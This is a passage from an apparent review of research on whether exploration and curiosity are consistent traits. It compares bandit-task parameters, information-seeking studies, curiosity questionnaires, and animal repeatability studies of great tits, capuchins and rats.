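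The correlation of 0.35 already accounts for noise, so noise can't explain why it isn't higher. About 12% of the variance in one bandit's value weight is shared with the other's. The correlation's positive sign depends on an assumption about coding. The original correlation was negative, and Pike and colleagues reversed one of the two parameters for the joint analysis. If the negative sign reflected more than coding, people who followed value closely in one bandit tended to follow it less in the other.

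Learning rates did not carry over between tasks, but this was a weak test because only two of the winning models contained a learning rate, and one of those was for the unreliable dot task.

Only the two-armed bandit measured directed exploration, so its weight could not be compared with the same parameter in another task. The weight correlated with three parameters from tasks that involve no exploration. The correlations were −0.18 with reward sensitivity in the effort task, and −0.19 with the learning rate and −0.18 with the influence of the instructions in the dot task. These are as large as the correlations between Witte and colleagues' horizon task and their other two bandits. A correlation below 0.2 between two measures of directed exploration is therefore poor evidence that both reflect a tendency to explore, since directed exploration can correlate just as strongly with how someone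 judges moving dots.

Pike and colleagues also asked whether parameters group by what they are supposed to measure or by the task they come from. A factor analysis of the full sample suggested four groups, one of which resembled the value weight. They then tested this arrangement on the retest data, against a model that put each task's parameters on a separate factor. The second model did better, with a fit index of 0.70 compared with 0.58. Neither came near the 0.9 that researchers usually require, and 115 people are few for such complicated models. (The published figures also include two other measures of fit, the AIC and the BIC. One of the BIC values is lower than the matching AIC, which can't happen in a sample of this size, so the remaining indices are a safer guide.)

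### Noise and learning rates in young people

Eckstein and colleagues combined three tasks to get a fuller picture of how learning develops in adolescence. The tasks gave contradictory results, so the team studied the contradiction instead. They tested 291 people aged 8 to 30, each in one session, and analysed data from the 247 who performed well enough in every task.

In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct guess won 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%. In the coin task, one of two boxes held a coin 75% of the time, the other was always empty, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the picture task, each picture had one correct key out of three. The correct key always won and never changed, but participants had to learn up to five pictures at once.

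The same people had very different parameters in the three tasks. The average learning rate from wins was 0.77 in the coin task, 0.22 in the butterfly task and 0.07 in the picture task. Each parameter varied more between tasks than between people within a task. A statement such as "this person has a learning rate of 0.2" is therefore meaningless unless the task is specified.

People could still have kept the same rank order across tasks. To test this, Eckstein and colleagues predicted each parameter in one task from the same parameter in another, after removing the effects of age. The coefficients are in standard deviations.

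| Parameter | Butterfly and coin | Butterfly and picture | Coin and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate from wins | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate from losses | not fitted | not fitted | −0.12 |

Decision noise, which is higher when the value weight is lower, carried over best, but only between the butterfly task and each of the other two tasks. The butterfly task was the most similar to both. Noise in the coin task did not overlap with noise in the picture task. This pattern would be strange if all three noise measures reflected one characteristic of the person, but it makes sense if each reflects a different mix of influences.

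Poor measurement doesn't explain these low figures. Eckstein and colleagues simulated players with the same parameters in all three tasks, fitted their data in the same way and found clear agreement for every parameter. Real people's parameters agreed significantly less across tasks in most cases. The exceptions were decision noise between the butterfly and picture tasks and the learning rate from wins between the butterfly and coin tasks. However, the simulated players' parameters stayed fixed throughout the session, while real people's may drift even within an hour.

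The learning rate from losses can differ between tasks even when the person is consistent. In the coin task, even the right box is empty a quarter of the time, so one failure is weak evidence that the box is wrong, and people who reacted strongly to failures did worse. In the picture task, a failure always means the key was wrong, and people who reacted strongly did better. Someone with good judgement would therefore have a low rate in the coin task and a high rate in the picture task. The correlation between the two rates was slightly negative (−0.12, p = 0.058), which fits this explanation but is too weak to prove it.

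Decision noise may carry over between tasks for reasons that have little to do with exploration. Eckstein and colleagues analysed how people differed across 39 measures of behaviour and 15 model parameters. The main dimension, which accounted for 25% of the variance, separated people who chose correctly, responded quickly and missed few trials from people who did not. In all three tasks, people with noisier decisions scored worse on this dimension. It resembles decision acuity, a general ability that another group had identified from 32 measures in 830 young people.

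In the picture task, a player who has found the correct key for a picture has nothing more to learn about it, so pressing another key is a slip or a lapse of memory. Yet noise in this task predicted noise in the butterfly task, where a surprising choice might still teach the player something.

### The same search with different pictures

Two tasks can give different results because they pose different problems. The experiment in *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* removed most of that difficulty by giving 129 people the same mathematical problem in two forms. In the spatial version, participants moved a marker around a grid of 64 squares. In the non-spatial version, they used the same arrow keys to change the tilt and number of stripes in a pattern, which also had 64 possible forms. Each square or pattern gave a noisy reward, and neighbouring ones gave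 similar rewards. Participants had 20 choices per round, too few to try everything, so they had to guess at the rest from what they had found.

Before each version, participants practised until they could match 9 out of 10 targets, so that failing to tell the patterns apart would not be mistaken for a different way of exploring. Fitting the model then gave three parameters for each person in each version: how far they generalised from one option to its neighbours, how large a bonus they gave to uncertain options, and how random their choices were.

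The correlations for these parameters are Kendall rank correlations, which give smaller values than the correlations used elsewhere. The correlation for random exploration was 0.43, which means that in about 72% of randomly chosen pairs of participants, the one who chose more randomly among the squares also did so among the stripes. The correlation was 0.18 for directed exploration (59% of pairs) and 0.13 for generalisation (about 57%), compared with 50% for guessing. If the parameters followed a bell curve, the ordinary correlations would be about 0.63, 0.28 and 0.20.

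Changing the pictures thus considerably changed how people ranked in directed exploration, even though the payoffs, the keys and the number of choices stayed the same. On average, participants also had smaller uncertainty bonuses and chose more randomly with the stripes. They still knew which options they were uncertain about, but used that uncertainty less when choosing. When asked about options they had never tried, they judged the rewards equally well in both versions, and they were less confident about options for which the model's estimates were less certain.

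Without a retest, one can't tell how much of the shortfall in directed exploration is due to noise. If the uncertainty bonus had a reliability of 0.5, as in Witte and colleagues' two better tasks, correcting for noise would raise the correlation from 0.28 to 0.56. That overlap would be substantial, but modest for two versions of the same game played one after the other.

Random exploration carried over much better, and so did success, with average rewards in the two versions correlating at 0.53. People who are good at this kind of game will tend to choose less randomly in both versions, so skill may explain both correlations.

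### Why choice variability carries over more than directed exploration

The studies used different tasks, models and age groups, but agree on the order of the two parameters wherever they measured both.

| Study | Choice variability (value weight, noise or temperature) | Directed exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Witte and colleagues, three bandits | 0.32 to 0.42 in the simplified models | 0.12 to 0.39 |
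| Pike and colleagues, two bandits | 0.23, or 0.35 estimated jointly | measured in one task only |
| Eckstein and colleagues, three learning tasks | 0.04 to 0.28 with age removed | not measured |
| *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, one search in two forms | 0.43 (rank correlation) | 0.18 (rank correlation) |

Part of the gap is probably due to measurement. Any choice between options that look unequal in value helps estimate the value weight, but the uncertainty bonus can be estimated only from choices between options that differ in familiarity. In ordinary bandits, the less familiar options usually also look worse, so the effects of uncertainty and value are hard to separate. The bonus also depends more on the task, because information is useful in some of these tasks and worthless in others.

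The variability that carries over between tasks may not be exploration. The horizon task can help test this, because the difference in value weight between long and short games should exclude most carelessness and forgetting. In Witte and colleagues' data, that difference had a reliability of 0.11, and the average difference across the group was clear in the first session but absent in the second. The value weight in long games alone, which includes all the carelessness and forgetting, had a reliability of 0.61.

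A person's general level of variability is the main thing that persists. There may also be an adaptive part that a difference score from only 80 games is too noisy to detect. Some people may also stay highly variable in every game, however many choices remain, because it has served them well. But in all three of Witte and colleagues' bandits, participants would typically have earned slightly more by following value more closely, and in Eckstein and colleagues' tasks the noisier people also missed more trials. For most people in these studies, a low value weight in several tasks is at least as likely to mean that they paid little attention or found the games difficult as that they were looking for something better.

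## Curiosity and the wish for information that brings no reward

In a bandit task, even a player who cares only about points has a reason to explore, because what she learns can earn her more points later, so her choices can't show whether she also likes finding things out. Psychologists who study curiosity therefore separate instrumental information, which helps a person gain something or avoid harm, from non-instrumental information, which she can't use for either purpose. A car's safety rating is instrumental for someone choosing a car, but not for someone who will never buy one.

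Non-instrumental information, which people can't use to increase their reward, gives a closer test of a drive to seek information for its own sake. If people still want it, the prospect of a bigger payout can't be the reason.

### Choosing which prize to see

The long games of the horizon task test instrumental information seeking, since the player can use what she learns. The short games come close to testing non-instrumental information seeking, but the machine she picks also determines her payout, so a player who picks the unfamiliar machine may simply enjoy gambling.

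An experiment run at Columbia University and online removed this ambiguity by letting people choose what they saw without changing what they won. On each of 90 trials, a participant saw two lotteries, each with five equally likely prizes. The computer drew one prize from each lottery, and the participant could reveal only one of the two. At the end, the participant was paid the sum of both prizes from one randomly chosen trial. Someone interested only in money therefore had no reason to prefer revealing one prize over the other.

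The lotteries differed in their average prize and in how widely their prizes varied. In one version, the standard deviation was 42 points for the wide lottery and 14 for the narrow one. Revealing the wide lottery's prize left the participant's total uncertain by only 14 points, compared with 42 if she revealed the narrow one's. A participant who wanted to know her total as precisely as possible should therefore always have revealed the wide lottery, whatever its average.

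Many people favoured the wide lottery, but many also favoured the one with the better average. The researchers think this is because people enjoy looking forward to a good prize, and enjoy it more once they are sure of it. The table counts only preferences that were statistically significant for the individual. In lotteries with losses, a "better" average means a smaller average loss.

| Which prize the person preferred to see | Gains (257 people) | Losses (140 people) |
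|---|---|---|
| Wide range and better average | 49% | 17% |
| Wide range, average irrelevant | 17% | 21% |
| Better average, range irrelevant | 18% | 20% |
| Better average and narrow range | 5% | 14% |
| Wide range and worse average | 5% | 17% |
| No clear preference | 5% | 11% |

Altogether, 71% favoured the wide lottery and 5% the narrow one when playing for gains. When playing with losses, 55% favoured the wide lottery and 14% the narrow one. A wish to reduce uncertainty is therefore common but some way from universal. Many people also seem to use information to make themselves feel good, so it is too simple to say they wanted it "for its own sake".

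The task may also exaggerate the wish for information, because participants had to reveal one prize and paid nothing to do so. In a related task, 90 people could accept a lower average prize to learn the result at once. The typical participant gave up about 27 points, worth about 5 cents. *Real or bogus*, a study of why people fall for phishing, let participants pay to learn which lottery had determined their earnings. Although the information was useless to them, 55% were willing to pay something for it. Those who would pay more also did worse on a quiz about online security, so this form of curiosity was somewhat related to behaviour outside the lottery.

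The 140 people who played both the gain and loss versions of the Columbia task were fairly consistent. The rank correlation between versions was 0.65 for how strongly uncertainty attracted them and 0.49 for how strongly the better average did. These correlations are higher than most between exploration tasks, but the two versions had the same layout and people did them in one session. Participants' choices between a sure amount and a risky lottery had little to do with which prizes they had wanted to see.

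### Three reasons for wanting to know

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, studied why people want to know some things and avoid learning others. They proposed that people want information when it is useful, when they expect knowing to feel better than not knowing, or when it concerns something they often think about. In five studies, 543 people rated how much they wanted each of 40 pieces of information. The information was about how friends and family might rate their traits in some studies, and about finance or health in others.

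Participants also rated each item on the three motives. From these ratings, Kelly and Sharot estimated how heavily each person weighted each motive:

wish to know = constant + b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × effect on feelings + b₃ × frequency of thought

The effect on feelings is how a person expects to feel if she finds out, minus how she expects to feel if she never does.

People who weight these motives differently can make opposite choices about the same information. For example, two hypothetical patients both rate a medical test as useful (2) but upsetting (−3), and they think about the illness equally often. The first gives usefulness a weight of 0.4 and feelings a weight of 0.1, so these two motives add 0.5 to her wish to know. The second gives usefulness 0.1 and feelings 0.4, so the same motives lower her wish by 1. The first will ask for the test result and the second will avoid it, even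 though they may be equally curious about most things.

All three motives predicted people's wish for information in every domain, but their importance varied. Kelly and Sharot call a motive dominant if its weight is at least 1.25 times each of the others.

| Dominant motive | Own traits (80 people) | Finance (122) | Health (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 20% | 43% | 58% |
| Feelings | 28% | 18% | 20% |
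| Frequency of thought | 26% | 20% | 11% |
| None | 26% | 20% | 11% |

These percentages probably exaggerate how much people differ, because each person's three weights come from only 40 ratings. Even if someone cared equally about all three motives, chance would often make one estimate 1.25 times as large as the others.

Retests are better evidence that the differences are real. When 124 people rated a new list of traits about three weeks later, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.30 for the weight on usefulness, 0.54 for feelings and 0.56 for frequency of thought. In finance, with 82 people, the figures were 0.32, 0.33 and 0.02. When people wanted to know about themselves, the weights on feelings and frequency of thought were therefore about as stable as directed exploration in Witte and colleagues' two better tasks. All three weights were much less stable than that for financial information,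 and people's rank order on frequency of thought was almost entirely lost.

The low figures for finance also limit what the data can show about consistency across domains. Kelly and Sharot had 47 of the finance participants also rate questions about health, on average five and a half months later. If the weight on usefulness is as unstable in health as in finance, the expected correlation between the two domains would be at most about 0.32, even if a person's underlying motive were the same in both. A study with 47 participants would fail to detect a correlation of that size about four times in ten.

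However, the weights do seem to reflect differences between people. In two samples, people who put more weight on how often they thought about a trait reported fewer symptoms of poor mental health, with a correlation of −0.24 in both.

The average wish to know was weak. In the first study of personal traits, it was 0.43 on a scale from −3 to 3, with a standard deviation of 1.30 across participants' averages. If those averages followed a bell curve, about 37% of participants on balance preferred not to know what their friends and family thought of them. Kelly and Sharot also cite a survey in which only about half of people wanted to know whether they had a genetic predisposition to cancer. Participants in their own studies never received the information, so the ratings measure what people said they wanted rather than what they would have looked at.

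### A common dimension across nine tasks

Kelly and Sharot varied the subject of the information but kept the same kind of rating, whereas Jach, Cools and colleagues (2024) varied the task itself in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*. They gave 820 people nine cognitive tasks testing several aspects of the demand for information, along with 15 personality measures. One dimension captured what the tasks had in common, and it contrasted directed exploration, which follows uncertainty, with random exploration.

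Jach and colleagues' result looks much more favourable to a general tendency than that of Anvari and colleagues, whose data from five tasks did not support a general exploration factor. But Anvari and colleagues mostly counted how much people explored, whereas the dimension that Jach and colleagues found describes how people explore. Someone who does a lot of both kinds of exploration and someone who does little of either could both score in the middle of that dimension.

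Counting how often players pick a worse-looking option can completely hide whether they do so at random or out of interest in the unknown. Two players who pick it equally often for these different reasons get the same count, but they differ greatly on a dimension that contrasts random with directed exploration. People could therefore explore in the same style in every task even if their counts hardly correlated across tasks.

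The models fitted in Witte and colleagues' study give some support to this explanation, because people who chose less randomly also tended to have larger uncertainty bonuses. This seems to agree with Jach and colleagues' nine-task study, although Witte and colleagues saw a conflict and one of the two studies used only bandits. Jach and colleagues' summary contrasts directed with random exploration, which most naturally puts low randomness and large bonuses at the same end of the scale.

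The analysis is therefore more likely than the tasks to explain the difference from Anvari and colleagues' results, though having nine tasks instead of five may also have helped. Finding a common dimension doesn't show that it is strong. If nine measures all correlated at only 0.1, their main dimension would explain 20% of the total variance, compared with 11% if they were unrelated. In a sample of 820, any correlation above about 0.07 is statistically significant. So all the tasks can share a real dimension even when most of what people do in each task is specific to that task.

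Differences in attention could produce this dimension even if everyone were equally curious, just as they could produce Witte and colleagues' two factors.

### What people say about their own curiosity

Personality questionnaires predicted where people fell on the dimension, but the traits usually considered central to curiosity were not the best predictors. Those traits are openness to experience, joyous exploration (pleasure in learning new things) and deprivation sensitivity (discomfort at not knowing an answer). Jach and colleagues found that need for cognition, which is the enjoyment of effortful thinking, predicted behaviour better. So did thrill seeking and stress tolerance, which concern how people respond to new and uncertain situations, as well as extraversion and behavioural inhibition (a tendency to hold back when something bad might happen).

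Other comparisons between questionnaires and tasks have had mixed results. In the Columbia experiment, fewer than 90 people also filled in personality scales, including some for curiosity. None of the scales was associated with how strongly uncertainty attracted people, but a sample that small would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time. In another pair of studies, openness and curiosity were related to wanting the answers in a trivia game, while discomfort with uncertainty was only partly related to wanting to know the result of a coin toss. With much larger samples, both Anvari and colleagues and Witte and colleagues found little or no connection between self-reports and exploration.

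A 2026 review, *Exploring the Convergence of Curiosity Across Behavioural Tasks and Personality Trait Questionnaires*, concludes that behavioural tasks and questionnaires overlap only mildly in how they measure curiosity, and that whether they correlate positively depends on the task and on which facet of curiosity the questionnaire covers. How curious people say they are is therefore a poor guide to what they will do in any particular task.

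One explanation is that questionnaires capture everyday behaviour that tasks miss. Questionnaires cover years of life in many settings, while a task records less than an hour in one. *Curiosity across the adult lifespan* lists several things outside the laboratory that researchers have linked to curiosity scales, including how often students ask questions, how well they do academically and how well people learn at work. Question-asking is the most relevant, because good marks could also come from ability or hard work.

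Other evidence for this explanation compares one self-report with another. In *Curiosity and mesolimbic functional connectivity drive information seeking in real life*, people with higher curiosity scores said they had looked for pandemic news more often during the first month of lockdown. The study had only about 30 participants, and curiosity did not predict how detailed, long or varied their searches were. *Curiosity for information predicts wellbeing mediated by loneliness during COVID-19 pandemic* reports a correlation of 0.25 between scores on a curiosity scale and people's ratings of how much they wanted information for themselves. For information about others, the correlation was 0.13 and not statistically significant.

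The other explanation is that scores on different questionnaires correlate because the questionnaires share a method. Someone who likes to think of herself as curious, or who tends to agree with any statement, will score high on all of them. *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity* tested the scales in China and found that they correlated strongly with one another, and that one underlying factor fitted four of them almost perfectly. But the same pattern would appear if the scales all measured one real trait, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

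The weak link between curiosity scales and tasks implies that they can't both be good measures of the same trait. Suppose two scales correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.1 with a task. If the whole 0.6 comes from a real trait, each scale correlates at 0.77 with the trait (0.77 × 0.77 = 0.6) and the task at only 0.13 (0.77 × 0.13 = 0.1), so the task hardly measures the trait at all. If the task instead correlated at a respectable 0.5 with the trait, each scale would correlate with it at only 0.2 (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The trait would then account for only 0.04 of the 0.6 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), and a shared way of answering would have to produce the rest.

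Shared method can't fully explain why the scales agree with one another, because it wouldn't make students ask more questions. It also doesn't readily explain why some scales predicted behaviour across nine tasks, although careless participants could have created part of that link by rushing through both the tasks and the questionnaires. The scales probably measure something about daily life but agree more than that alone would justify. Records of what people look up, ask or read would be a better test than another questionnaire, if the analysis allowed for differences in opportunity.

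## Consistency of exploration in animals

Animals can't fill in questionnaires, so researchers study their personalities by observing their behaviour. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and breed, have some advantages over psychologists because they can test the same animals for years, raise them under the same conditions and work out which ones are related. Like psychologists, they have asked whether an individual that explores a lot in one test will do so again when retested, and whether it will also explore a lot in a different test.

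### Strange rooms and strange objects

In an open-field test, a researcher puts an animal in an empty arena and records how much it moves. A novel-room test is similar, except that the room contains things to visit. In a novel-object test, the researcher places something unfamiliar near the animal and records its reaction. Many researchers measure only the latency to approach, the time the animal takes to come within a set distance of the object.

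The great tit, a small European songbird, is one of the most studied species in this field. According to *Gender and Personality Differences in Response to Social Stressors in Great Tits*, Verbeek and colleagues developed the standard tests for it in 1994, one with a novel room and two with novel objects. *Learning speed is affected by personality and reproductive investment in a songbird* describes a typical room test, which uses a 4 by 2.4 metre room containing five artificial trees with four branches each. The observer darkens the room, slides open the bird's door and turns on the light, which encourages the bird to enter. For two minutes the observer counts the bird's flights around the room and hops between branches, and the total is its exploration score.

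A bird that hops back and forth between two branches can get the same score as one that inspects all five trees, and either bird may be looking for a way out. The room also has no familiar option with a known reward, so the bird gives up nothing by exploring. These tests therefore measure exploration in a looser sense than bandit tasks do.

### Repeatability

Behavioural ecologists call the stability of a score its repeatability, meaning the share of the variance that lies between individuals (also known as the intraclass correlation). *The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) combined 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species and found an average repeatability of 0.37. At that level, if scores follow a bell curve, about 62 of every 100 animals in the upper half on one occasion will be in the upper half on the next. Animals therefore differ consistently, but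 most of the variation in any one measurement comes from something other than these consistent differences.

This average covers behaviours such as courtship, aggression and parental care. Only seven of the 759 estimates concern exploration, and they come from two studies, one of great tits and one of chaffinches. Some of the broader patterns still matter for interpreting exploration tests. After leaving out two unusually large studies, Bell and colleagues found higher repeatability when less than a year separated the measurements. Repeatability was also higher in the field than in the laboratory, although conditions in the field presumably vary more. An animal in the field may keep the same territory and neighbours, which could make its behaviour look consistent even if its character had little effect.

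A repeatable score doesn't show that an animal is consistent across different kinds of test. Bell and colleagues make this distinction and suggest a separate meta-analysis of correlations across contexts.

### Great tits in two kinds of test

Estimates of the room test's repeatability vary. *The Female Perspective of Personality in a Wild Songbird* reports 0.40, similar to figures for other populations in western Europe. Females were less consistent than males because their scores varied more from one test to the next, although the two sexes had similar average scores. *Individual-level personality influences social foraging and collective behaviour in wild birds* reports 0.34 for wild birds caught at Wytham in England, kept overnight and tested the next morning.

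*Prior experience of captivity affects behavioural responses to ‘novel’ environments* reports the lowest estimate, 0.12. The plausible range is almost zero to 0.34, so this estimate doesn't clearly contradict the Wytham figure. In the same study, young birds explored more if they had already spent time in captivity. A room is evidently not equally novel to every bird, so differences that look like personality may partly reflect experience.

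Genes also contribute to the differences between birds. Heritability is the share of the variance in a score that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. Repeatability sets its upper limit, because an animal's genes stay the same for life and so can explain only the lasting part of its behaviour. *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviours with implications for behavioural syndromes* (Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg, 2012) cites a 2002 study by Dingemanse and colleagues among those that found modest heritability for exploration or risk-taking.

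These findings don't show that the room test measures a general tendency to explore. *Exploration behaviour in a different light* (Arvidsson and colleagues, 2017) tested this by giving great tits both the standard test and a new one. The new arena had eight large rooms connected by corridors, and the researchers recorded how active each bird was and how many rooms it visited. Both measures were repeatable within and between years, but neither activity nor exploration correlated between the two tests. The researchers conclude that, in the population they studied, the standard test measures something specific to its own setting.

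This result is surprising because both tests put a bird in an unfamiliar indoor space and record where it goes. If a bird's score in one unfamiliar room doesn't predict its score in eight, it seems unlikely to predict how the bird looks for food or a mate. Crows and their relatives may be even less consistent. *Individual exploratory responses are not repeatable across time or context* reports the result in its title for pinyon jays, Clark's nutcrackers, California scrub jays and black-billed magpies.

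Other great tit researchers view the room score more favourably. *Sex‐specific responses to territorial intrusions in a communication network* describes it as repeatable and as a predictor of behaviour in many other contexts, including how territorial males respond vocally to intruders. Both views could be right if the score mainly reflects how quickly and forcefully a bird reacts to any challenge. It could then predict the bird's response to a rival without predicting how many rooms the bird will visit.

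### Correlations between different behaviours

Behavioural ecologists use the term "behavioural syndrome" for a set of behaviours that vary together across individuals. For example, the animals that explore most might also be the most aggressive and take the most risks. Garamszegi and colleagues combined 105 estimates of the correlations between activity, aggression, exploration and risk-taking, from more than 50 species of vertebrates.

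The average correlation was 0.26. Weak and negative results were rarer than expected, which suggests that some studies with such results were never published. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.20, with a range from 0.14 to 0.26. The positive sign is informative because evolution could in principle link two behaviours in either direction. But with a correlation of 0.20, each behaviour explains only 4% of the variance in the other.

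Most studies were also far too small to detect such a link. A study needs 198 animals to detect a true correlation of 0.20 four times out of five, but the average study had 45, which gives it only about a one in four chance. Even if a study of 45 animals finds a correlation of zero, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.29, so a single null result can't rule out a modest link.

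Results varied widely even within a species. Eleven estimates from great tits ranged from −0.22 to 0.57, and eleven from three-spined sticklebacks, a small fish, ranged from 0.04 to 0.81. If the true correlation were 0.2, most samples of 45 would give estimates between about −0.10 and 0.46 by chance. Differences between populations or between research groups' methods probably explain some of the remaining spread.

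Garamszegi and colleagues also give a more complete version of the attenuation formula. In the notation below, R₁ and R₂ are the repeatabilities of the two scores:

observed correlation = lasting correlation × √(R₁ × R₂) + momentary correlation × √((1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂))

The lasting correlation is between the animals' long-term averages. The momentary correlation is between their temporary departures from those averages, such as when a hungry bird is both more active and more aggressive than usual. Only the lasting correlation is evidence of a behavioural syndrome. If both behaviours have a repeatability of 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.20 could come from a lasting correlation of 0.5 with no momentary correlation, or from a momentary correlation of 0.33 with no lasting correlation.

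Testing each animal only once can't distinguish these cases, but two patterns in the meta-analysis suggest that much of the observed correlation is lasting. The correlation was stronger for more repeatable behaviours, as the first term of the formula predicts. It was also no stronger when the two tests were close together in time, when hunger or stress should have affected both most similarly. If the momentary correlation is zero, the average repeatability of 0.48 in these studies implies a lasting correlation of about 0.42.

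Correlations were stronger when researchers measured both behaviours in the same place, such as the same room or aquarium. An animal that is at ease in a particular tank may be both active and bold there without being so elsewhere.

### When a short latency means little fear

In 2013, Carter and colleagues objected that behavioural ecologists use one name for several different traits. An animal that approaches a new object quickly may be interested in it, or may simply not be afraid. Suppose a very curious but nervous monkey hangs back for a minute and then examines the object thoroughly, while an indifferent but fearless one walks past it after five seconds without stopping. If exploration is measured by latency, the time an animal takes to approach the object, the second monkey is rated as more exploratory.

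In *Novelty at second glance*, Takola, Krause and colleagues (2021) reviewed 254 results from 113 studies that used novel objects, and found that researchers used inconsistent names for the trait they were measuring. Researchers who put food near the object mostly called the trait neophobia, or fear of new things. Those who didn't use food called it boldness, exploration or neophobia. Takola and colleagues recommend "object neophobia" or its opposite, "object neophilia", because these terms describe the test most specifically.

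The novel-object test is fairly reliable. Its average repeatability was 0.47, with 0.52 over short intervals and 0.44 over long ones. Results varied a lot even within a species, and the time between tests and reuse of the same object explained very little of this variation. Individuals differ consistently in how they respond to the test, but stable differences in fear would produce the same result as stable differences in curiosity.

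Correlations with other behaviours better indicate what the tests measure. *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviors with implications for behavioral syndromes* (Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg, 2013) analysed the two main kinds of exploration test separately, using data from 81 papers. Exploration of a novel environment correlated at 0.35 with general activity, but exploration of a novel object correlated at only 0.07. Repeatability was about the same for all the behaviours, so noise doesn't explain the difference. Novel-object scores were still linked to risk-taking after allowing for the other behaviours.

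The correlation of 0.35 is not very surprising, since a room score that counts flights and hops partly measures activity. The two tests seem to reflect different mixtures of influences. Two researchers who report "exploration", one from a room test and the other from an object test, may therefore be studying different things, as may two psychologists who calculate "random exploration" in different ways.

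A study of brown capuchin monkeys at Edinburgh Zoo illustrates the problem. In *Cooperation in brown capuchin monkeys*, Baruah, Call and Seed (2026) studied which monkeys would work together to open a food box that needed two animals. They first introduced two simpler kinds of food box and timed how long each monkey took to come within 15 centimetres of each. They ranked the monkeys by speed and called each monkey's average rank its "exploratory tendency".

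The score predicted cooperation well. Each additional place in the average ranking was associated with 41% more successful joint efforts in one group and 37% more in the other. Baruah and colleagues caution that their measure of curiosity reflects less hesitation towards new things, not an active search for novelty or a stable personality trait. They add that a monkey's social rank may have affected how soon it could get near a box. The boxes also contained food, so hunger could have affected the scores.

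### Rats in the horizon task

The horizon task avoids part of this problem because it measures choices between a known and a less familiar option. Wang, Gerken and colleagues adapted it for rats in *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*. The rats played in a circular arena 1.5 metres across. In each game, two feeders each gave a fixed amount of sugar water, from 0 to 5 drops. A blinking light first guided the rat to one feeder up to three times. Both feeders then lit up, and the rat could choose freely between them 1, 6 or 15 times before the game ended. As in the human version, a longer game should make the player more willing to try the unknown option.

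The rats did use what they had learned. They tried the unknown feeder 95% of the time when the known one gave nothing, and 28% of the time when it gave 5 drops. No feeder gave more than 5 drops, so the rats that left a 5-drop feeder could not get a larger reward. They either made a mistake or had some other motive.

The length of the game affected rats and humans differently. In the first experiment, six rats played games of different lengths on different days, and length had no significant effect on how often they tried the unknown feeder. In the second experiment, four rats played short and long games in the same session, and they tried the unknown feeder less often in the long ones. In a similar computer game, 40 students instead explored more when they had more choices left.

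Wang and colleagues summarise each rat's behaviour with an exploration threshold, the number of drops from the known feeder at which the rat is equally likely to choose either feeder. Their model gave a 96% probability that the threshold was lower in long games when the rat had made the first visit by choice, 89% when a light had guided it once, and 76% when a light had guided it three times. With four rats, this is modest evidence that rats reverse the human pattern, in which the threshold is higher in long games. The safer conclusion is that the rats showed no sign of that increase.

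Wang and colleagues conclude that rats use directed exploration, but whether they do depends on the definition. The rats showed some directed exploration if it means a bias towards the option they know less about. In the first experiment, they chose the unknown feeder 59% of the time at the start of six-choice games and 52% at the start of fifteen-choice games. An animal that cared only about its next reward would choose it about half the time, since the unknown feeder is equally likely to be better or worse. The students chose the unknown option 70% to 74% of the time in games with more than one choice. However, the human task scores directed exploration as seeking more information when it is more useful, and the four rats in the second experiment would have a negative score on that measure.

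Another experiment suggests that novelty itself may attract rats. The feeders gave random amounts on every visit, so the rats had nothing to learn, but they still switched to the unvisited feeder more often on their first free choice than they switched feeders later. But they had already played many ordinary games and may have switched out of habit.

Wang and colleagues consider several reasons for the reversed effect. Rats may settle for a feeder that is good enough, because a wasted run across the arena takes more effort than a student's wasted key press. This could explain why they explore less than humans, but not why they explore even less in long games. Rats might also treat short games as a sign that the world changes quickly, which would be a reason to keep checking. But this can't be the whole explanation, because random payouts raised the rats' thresholds and made their choices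 noisier, while the length of the game changed only the threshold. A third possibility is that the first choice is less urgent in a long game, because there is plenty of time to try the other feeder later.

Rats' exploration depended more clearly on how they first learned about a feeder than on the length of the game. They were more likely to try the other feeder after a light had guided them to the first one than after they had chosen the first one themselves. Under the model, the probability of this difference was above 98% for both game lengths. A preference for one feeder could explain part of the difference, since a rat that chooses its favourite first has a reason to stay there.

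These results weaken the case for a single exploration mechanism across species. Rats and students both tried the unknown option more when the known one was poor, and testing only that could easily have suggested that they explore in the same way. The mechanism could still be the same if the rats understood the situation differently. Students saw on the screen how many choices remained, while rats had to learn what a sound or a starting place meant. A sample of four rats is too small to settle the question or to show whether individual rats explore consistently.

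### What years of data and family trees add

Individual animals and people show a broadly similar pattern. The table's figures for people come from the studies by Anvari and colleagues and by Witte and colleagues.

| | Same test, repeated | Different tests |
|---|---|---|
| Great tits | 0.12 to 0.40 in the room test | No correlation found between two room tests |
| Animals generally | 0.37 for all behaviours, 0.47 for novel objects | 0.20 between different behaviours |
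| People, counts of behaviour | 0.44 to 0.69 | 0.23 at most |
| People, directed exploration in bandit tasks | 0.30 to 0.51 | 0.12 to 0.39 |

Both people and animals are moderately consistent when they repeat a test and much less predictable when the test changes. The correlations in the last column measure rather different things, though. The human tasks were all supposed to measure exploration, so a correlation of 0.20 between them is disappointing. The animal figure of 0.20 mostly reflects links between behaviours with different functions, such as exploration and aggression, so a weak correlation there doesn't mean that the tests measured those behaviours badly.

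Animal studies can follow individuals for longer. Anvari and colleagues retested people after one month and Witte and colleagues after six weeks, whereas Arvidsson and colleagues found that great tits were consistent from one year to the next. Repeated testing also makes individual scores more precise. If a single test has a repeatability of 0.37, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.70. Repeating two different tests on the same animals lets researchers separate the lasting correlation between them from the momentary one. According to Garamszegi and colleagues, most studies of behavioural syndromes have not done this because they measured each animal only once.

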